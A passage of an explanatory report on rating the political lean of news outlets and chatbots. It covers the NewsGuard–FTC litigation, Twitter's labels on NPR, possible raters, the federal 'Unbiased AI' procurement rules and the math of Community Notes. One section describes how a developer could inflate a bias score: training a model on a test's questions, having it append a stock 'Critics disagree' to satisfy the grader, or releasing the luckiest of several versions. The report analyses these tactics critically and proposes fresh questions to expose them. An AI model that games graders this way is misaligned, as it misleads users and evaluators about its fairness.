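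The judge ruled against NewsGuard on narrow grounds. NewsGuard's lawyer said the decision was based on the question of harm. It did not settle whether the ratings are biased, whether the agencies colluded or whether the FTC retaliated, and the judge left NewsGuard free to ask again.

Another judge in the same court had reached a different result in a similar case. Media Matters for America, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, received an FTC demand on the same day as NewsGuard. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked that demand in August 2025, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". Media Matters had shown specific effects, including trouble keeping staff and exclusion from other groups' discussions about the FTC. Ferguson contrasted NewsGuard with such cases by pointing out that it had kept publishing as before. A rater that keeps publishing under pressure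 weakens its claim that the pressure is silencing it. The FTC withdrew the Media Matters demand in April 2026 as well.

NewsGuard appealed at once and, in May, asked the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to speed up the case. It argued in its brief that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The court heard the case in October, and the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and the restrictions on the agencies remain in force.

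### When Twitter labeled NPR

In the NewsGuard dispute, a private rater accuses the government of interfering. A platform can cause a different kind of dispute by writing the labels itself. In April 2023, about six months after Elon Musk bought it, Twitter labeled the main account of NPR, the American public radio network, "US state-affiliated media". It used similar labels for Russia's RT and China's Xinhua.

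Twitter's rules reserved the label for outlets whose editorial content a government controls. Until Twitter deleted the example, the rules named NPR as a publicly financed outlet that didn't qualify. At the time, NPR got less than 1 percent of its budget directly from the federal government. After a few days, Twitter changed the label to "government-funded media", which was closer to the truth but still misleading about how much government money NPR received.

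NPR announced on April 12 that it would stop posting from all 52 of its official accounts. Later that month, Twitter removed these labels from every outlet. The label on NPR had been inaccurate, but users also lost accurate warnings about RT and Xinhua, which are government-controlled.

A separate rater might have avoided the mistake by following its own published definition, or by asking NPR for comment first, as NewsGuard does before it publishes a failing mark. Twitter wrote the definition, applied it and displayed the label, and it could change any of these overnight, so NPR had nobody else to appeal to.

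NPR could leave Twitter without losing much web traffic, since less than 2 percent of it came from there. Newsmax can't opt out of NewsGuard's ratings, because a rater doesn't need an outlet's permission to score it. Newsmax took its complaint to the FTC instead.

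## Who would issue ratings of chatbots

Chatbot ratings could come from the company itself, an outside evaluator, a government that buys chatbots, or users. Raters outside the company may need its help, because it controls the system prompt, the records of what people ask, and upcoming versions. News raters don't need an outlet's help, since everything they rate is already public.

| Issuer | What it can examine | Whom it depends on | Who can put pressure on it |
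|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything, including real conversations and unreleased versions | Customers and investors | Its own managers, and governments that buy from it |
| Outside evaluator | Versions open to the public or to clients | Clients, investors or donors | Clients, the companies it rates, governments |
| Government buyer | The product it buys, plus any documents its contract requires | Elected officials | The party in power |
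| Users | Their own conversations | The platform that counts their votes | Organized groups of voters, and the platform |

### The company

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish bias scores for their own models. No outsider could have run OpenAI's check of real ChatGPT traffic. A developer can also test a model and fix it before release.

A company that rates its own chatbots has a conflict of interest, because it gains from a good score and also defines bias, writes the questions, picks the grader and decides whether to publish. The results don't always flatter the company. Anthropic's test, for example, put a Google model and an xAI model slightly ahead of its own. But a company can score its models honestly and still mislead people by choosing the definition of bias that best suits those models.

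A developer can also publish very little about its own chatbot's bias. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card, a document describing a model's testing and risks. A later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what xAI had done to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

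If a test is published, a developer could also train its model on the questions or reward it for whatever the grader counts. If the grader looks for opposing views, the model may learn to end every answer with "Critics disagree", which would earn credit without informing the user.

A score can rise without any such training. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions of a model, and each would treat 90 percent of all prompt pairs evenly. On a test of 400 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about 1.5 points. If those errors are independent, the top-scoring version will get about 92.3 percent on average. The developer releases that version and publishes its score, although it is no better than the other nine.

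New, unpublished questions would expose memorized answers and lucky scores, because scores inflated by either would fall back toward the model's real level. A stock phrase like "Critics disagree" would earn the same credit on new questions, so people would have to read some of the answers to catch it. Training toward a test can be legitimate, though. If a test covered most of what people ask and stock phrases couldn't fool its grader, the easiest way to pass would be to treat both sides fairly.

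### Outside evaluators and their customers

Forum AI, the company behind NewsBench, is an outside evaluator that also does business with AI companies. Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news at Meta, founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company raised $3 million in a round led by the investment firm Lerer Hippeau. The venture fund of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also invested.

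Forum AI charges clients a monthly fee to evaluate their AI systems, using software and a network of more than 500 experts. It also supplies AI companies with data for training models on sensitive subjects. *Campbell Brown*, a speaker page from the technology conference HumanX, describes Forum AI's work as helping AI labs, businesses and government contractors meet new requirements on bias, neutrality and accuracy. The company is likely to gain customers if governments make more such rules.

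The companies Forum AI grades in public are therefore also potential customers. NewsBench's first results left out Perplexity, and readers would want to know whether it or any of the four companies graded pays Forum AI. Forum AI doesn't seem to be flattering the companies it graded, since it reported a 90 percent chance that a leading chatbot's answer about the midterm elections would have a material flaw. But an evaluator that sells help with improving scores can also benefit from reporting bad ones.

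Selling training data creates a more specific problem. If a developer trained a model on Forum AI's data and the model then did better on NewsBench, it might have become fairer, or it might only have learned to match the preferences of Forum AI's experts. Its score wouldn't show which had happened if the same experts had shaped both the data and the test. Forum AI could use separate experts for each, or have another evaluator retest any model trained on its data.

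Forum AI adjusted its automated judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time, so the ratings depend heavily on who the experts are. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, by Forum AI, calls choosing experts arguably the most consequential decision in designing an evaluation. Its expert network includes Larry Summers, a Democratic former treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former speaker of the House. But on trade or foreign policy, senior figures from the two parties may agree with each other more than with their own voters. An answer that both Summers and McCarthy consider neutral could still strike many Democrats and Republicans as slanted.

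Axios adds that some of the experts are paid and some own shares in the company. Others take part because they want chatbots to cite their expertise, so they have a personal interest in which sources a chatbot treats as good.

Advocacy groups don't need AI companies as customers, but they want them to change. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that has long criticized NewsGuard, now publishes studies of chatbots. Dan Schneider, one of its vice presidents, told Fox News that chatbots rely too heavily on left-wing media and that AI should be "a neutral tool for information". He praised Grok for letting users see its sources. The group's president said chatbots "cannot be trusted", so the group also wants the public to be more suspicious of them.

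The center found that in January, ChatGPT denied that anyone named Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. Kirk, a conservative activist, was killed in September 2025. The error was serious, but it isn't good evidence of a political lean, because a model whose training data ended before the killing and which didn't search the web would have made the same mistake about a Democrat. Fox News had its own interest in criticizing chatbots for leaving out embarrassing posts by a Democratic Senate candidate, because it had just published the story.

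Critics of Grok use examples in a similar way. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a coalition that warned the White House that federal use of Grok breaks the government's own rules on neutral AI. The coalition cited answers that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. Such reports are useful because they identify specific answers that others can investigate. They can't serve as ratings, since a list of bad answers doesn't show how many good ones the chatbot gave.

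### The government as a buyer

These rules come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas".

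The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in a memo known as M-26-04. In it, OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, risks and test scores
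- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A vendor could supply all four without measuring political lean. An agency may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, but it doesn't have to. Vought gives the example of testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, which is the approach Anthropic uses.

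The memo does not ban any particular model (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). It exempts national security systems and, for the most part, models with a free, open-source license. Agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The neutrality principle contains an exception that is relevant to labels. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A user who asks for a speech against gun control has prompted the judgment. The words "readily accessible" seem to cover disclosure, such as when a company instructs its chatbot to favor low taxes and shows that instruction to every user. Disclosing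 a lean might therefore make it acceptable, as AllSides would argue for newspapers. But disclosure may not be enough, because the principle also requires models to be neutral in general.

The ban also applies only to judgments that developers build in intentionally. If a model leans left because of the text it learned from, its developer can say the lean was unintentional. An agency could still object that the model isn't a neutral tool, but the memo gives no way to measure neutrality.

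In May 2026, the Energy Department went further with the contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which covers a model's default behavior, whether or not anyone intended it. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers may not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, recheck their systems every year and give the department summaries on request. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it without charge, or the department can withhold payment.

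Read literally, the ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint conflicts with truth-seeking, because a correct answer about vaccines and autism disadvantages the view that vaccines cause autism. The clause also sets no threshold for lean, so a contractor can't know in advance how much is too much. It doesn't cover the management contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

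Hickok's main criticism of OMB memo M-26-04 is that vendors evaluate their own models. They can tune the models to well-known tests, and they receive users' complaints about their own products. An earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. M-26-04 also requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers already had contracts. The Energy Department's clause addresses a little of this criticism by giving the government a say in which tests contractors use, but the contractors still run the tests.

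The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then considered running tests itself. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations objected in August that a GSA draft would let the government judge models by its own benchmarks without defining neutrality. An administration could then push developers to adopt its politics by failing their models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the draft's critics, and the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed provisions.

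GSA's final clause drops most of that language, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's answers materially more biased. This rule could help keep ratings current if contractors retest their models after each change.

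The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order and the OMB memo remain in place, and GSA can still request documents and testing methods related to the principles.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology were among the groups that had objected with EPIC. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that testing for bias is reasonable but that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less opportunity for political misuse, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

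Hickok and EPIC's coalition worry about opposite dangers. Vendors that run the tests can make their own products look good, and officials who run them can punish models whose answers they dislike. Officials have more power, because the government can stop buying a model, while a vendor can only mislead its customers. An independent evaluator using a published definition of neutrality would reduce both dangers, but the government would still choose the evaluator and the definition.

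None of these rules gives the public a rating. Vendors send their documents and test results to agencies, and the warnings the Energy Department requires for users concern accuracy rather than lean. No American law appears to require chatbots to display a lean label. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the risk of bias in some systems, but not to label their lean. A US law that required such a label would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because it would force companies to publish a contested opinion about their own products. The government has more freedom to set conditions on what it buys.

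### Users and the Community Notes method

Users could rate chatbots without waiting for a company or an official to do it. The result of a simple vote would depend on who chose to vote, but X, formerly Twitter, has a method that largely avoids this problem. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

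X counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Its software then tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *q* + (*v* × *s*)

Here *m* is a baseline for all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, and *s* is the note's slant. When *v* and *s* have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. *q* is the part of a note's support that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. X uses *q* as the note's score, and a note generally needs a score of about 0.40 to appear.

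The software uses only the ratings, with no information about who is on the left or right. It looks for the values that best predict those ratings, so people who tend to agree end up with similar values of *v*. It also penalizes large values, and penalizes a large *q* more than a large *s*. It therefore treats support as partisan where it can, and gives a note credit only for the remaining support.

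Suppose 80 raters on the left (*v* = −1) and 20 on the right (*v* = +1) judge two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, *m* and *g* add up to 0.30 for everyone, and there is no penalty.

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, all | Slant (*s*) | Score (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 79% | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

Raters on the left give Note A an average of 0.95, and raters on the right give it 0.15. The formula gives 0.95 = 0.30 + *q* − *s* for the left and 0.15 = 0.30 + *q* + *s* for the right. Adding the two equations gives 1.10 = 0.60 + 2*q*, so *q* is 0.25 and *s* is −0.40. Note A would win an ordinary vote, but X would show only Note B. Another thousand left-wing raters who voted like the first 80 wouldn't change either score.

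With two groups like these, the result matches the equal weighting in AllSides's blind survey. X's version doesn't have to ask people about their politics, so nobody can gain influence by lying on a questionnaire. A group could still vote like the other side for a few months to get that side's viewpoint score, then use it to support its own notes.

The formula could apply to chatbots if users rated whether an answer was fair. But usually only one person sees a chatbot answer, while thousands may see the same post on X. Suppose a right-leaning user, with *v* = +1, rates an answer as unfair. The formula gives 0 = 0.30 + *q* + *s*, which is one equation with two unknowns. If *q* is −0.30 and *s* is 0, everybody would call the answer unfair. If *q* is 0.20 and *s* is −0.50, every left-leaning user would call it fair. The vote fits both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the answer is bad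 or the user merely disagrees with it.

If the user agreed, a company could remove personal details from an answer and show it to other people with different views. Their ratings would come too late for that user, but the company could use them to check automated labels. It could also combine votes on all answers to the same question. This works only if the answers are nearly the same, and a sycophantic chatbot's answers would vary with users' views.

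Another option is to attach the notes to questions instead of answers. A volunteer might write, "Economists disagree about how many jobs a large minimum-wage increase would eliminate." If people with different viewpoints found the note helpful, the chatbot could show it whenever someone asked about a large increase. Many people would then see and rate the same text, as they do on X. But the note might repeat what an answer already said, and unusual questions would have no notes.

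Community Notes does not use *s* to decide which notes to show, but a lean label would need it. An answer with the same ratings as Note A would have a slant of −0.40, meaning it appealed to the left. However, like audience measures of newspapers, *s* describes who likes a text rather than what it contains.

Users would also depend on whoever counted the votes. In ChatGPT, OpenAI would count them, and it has an interest in the result. X publishes its code and rating data, so outsiders can recalculate a note's score and read the post it concerns. A chatbot company could publish its code and the votes too, but outsiders couldn't judge whether the votes were reasonable without reading other people's private conversations.
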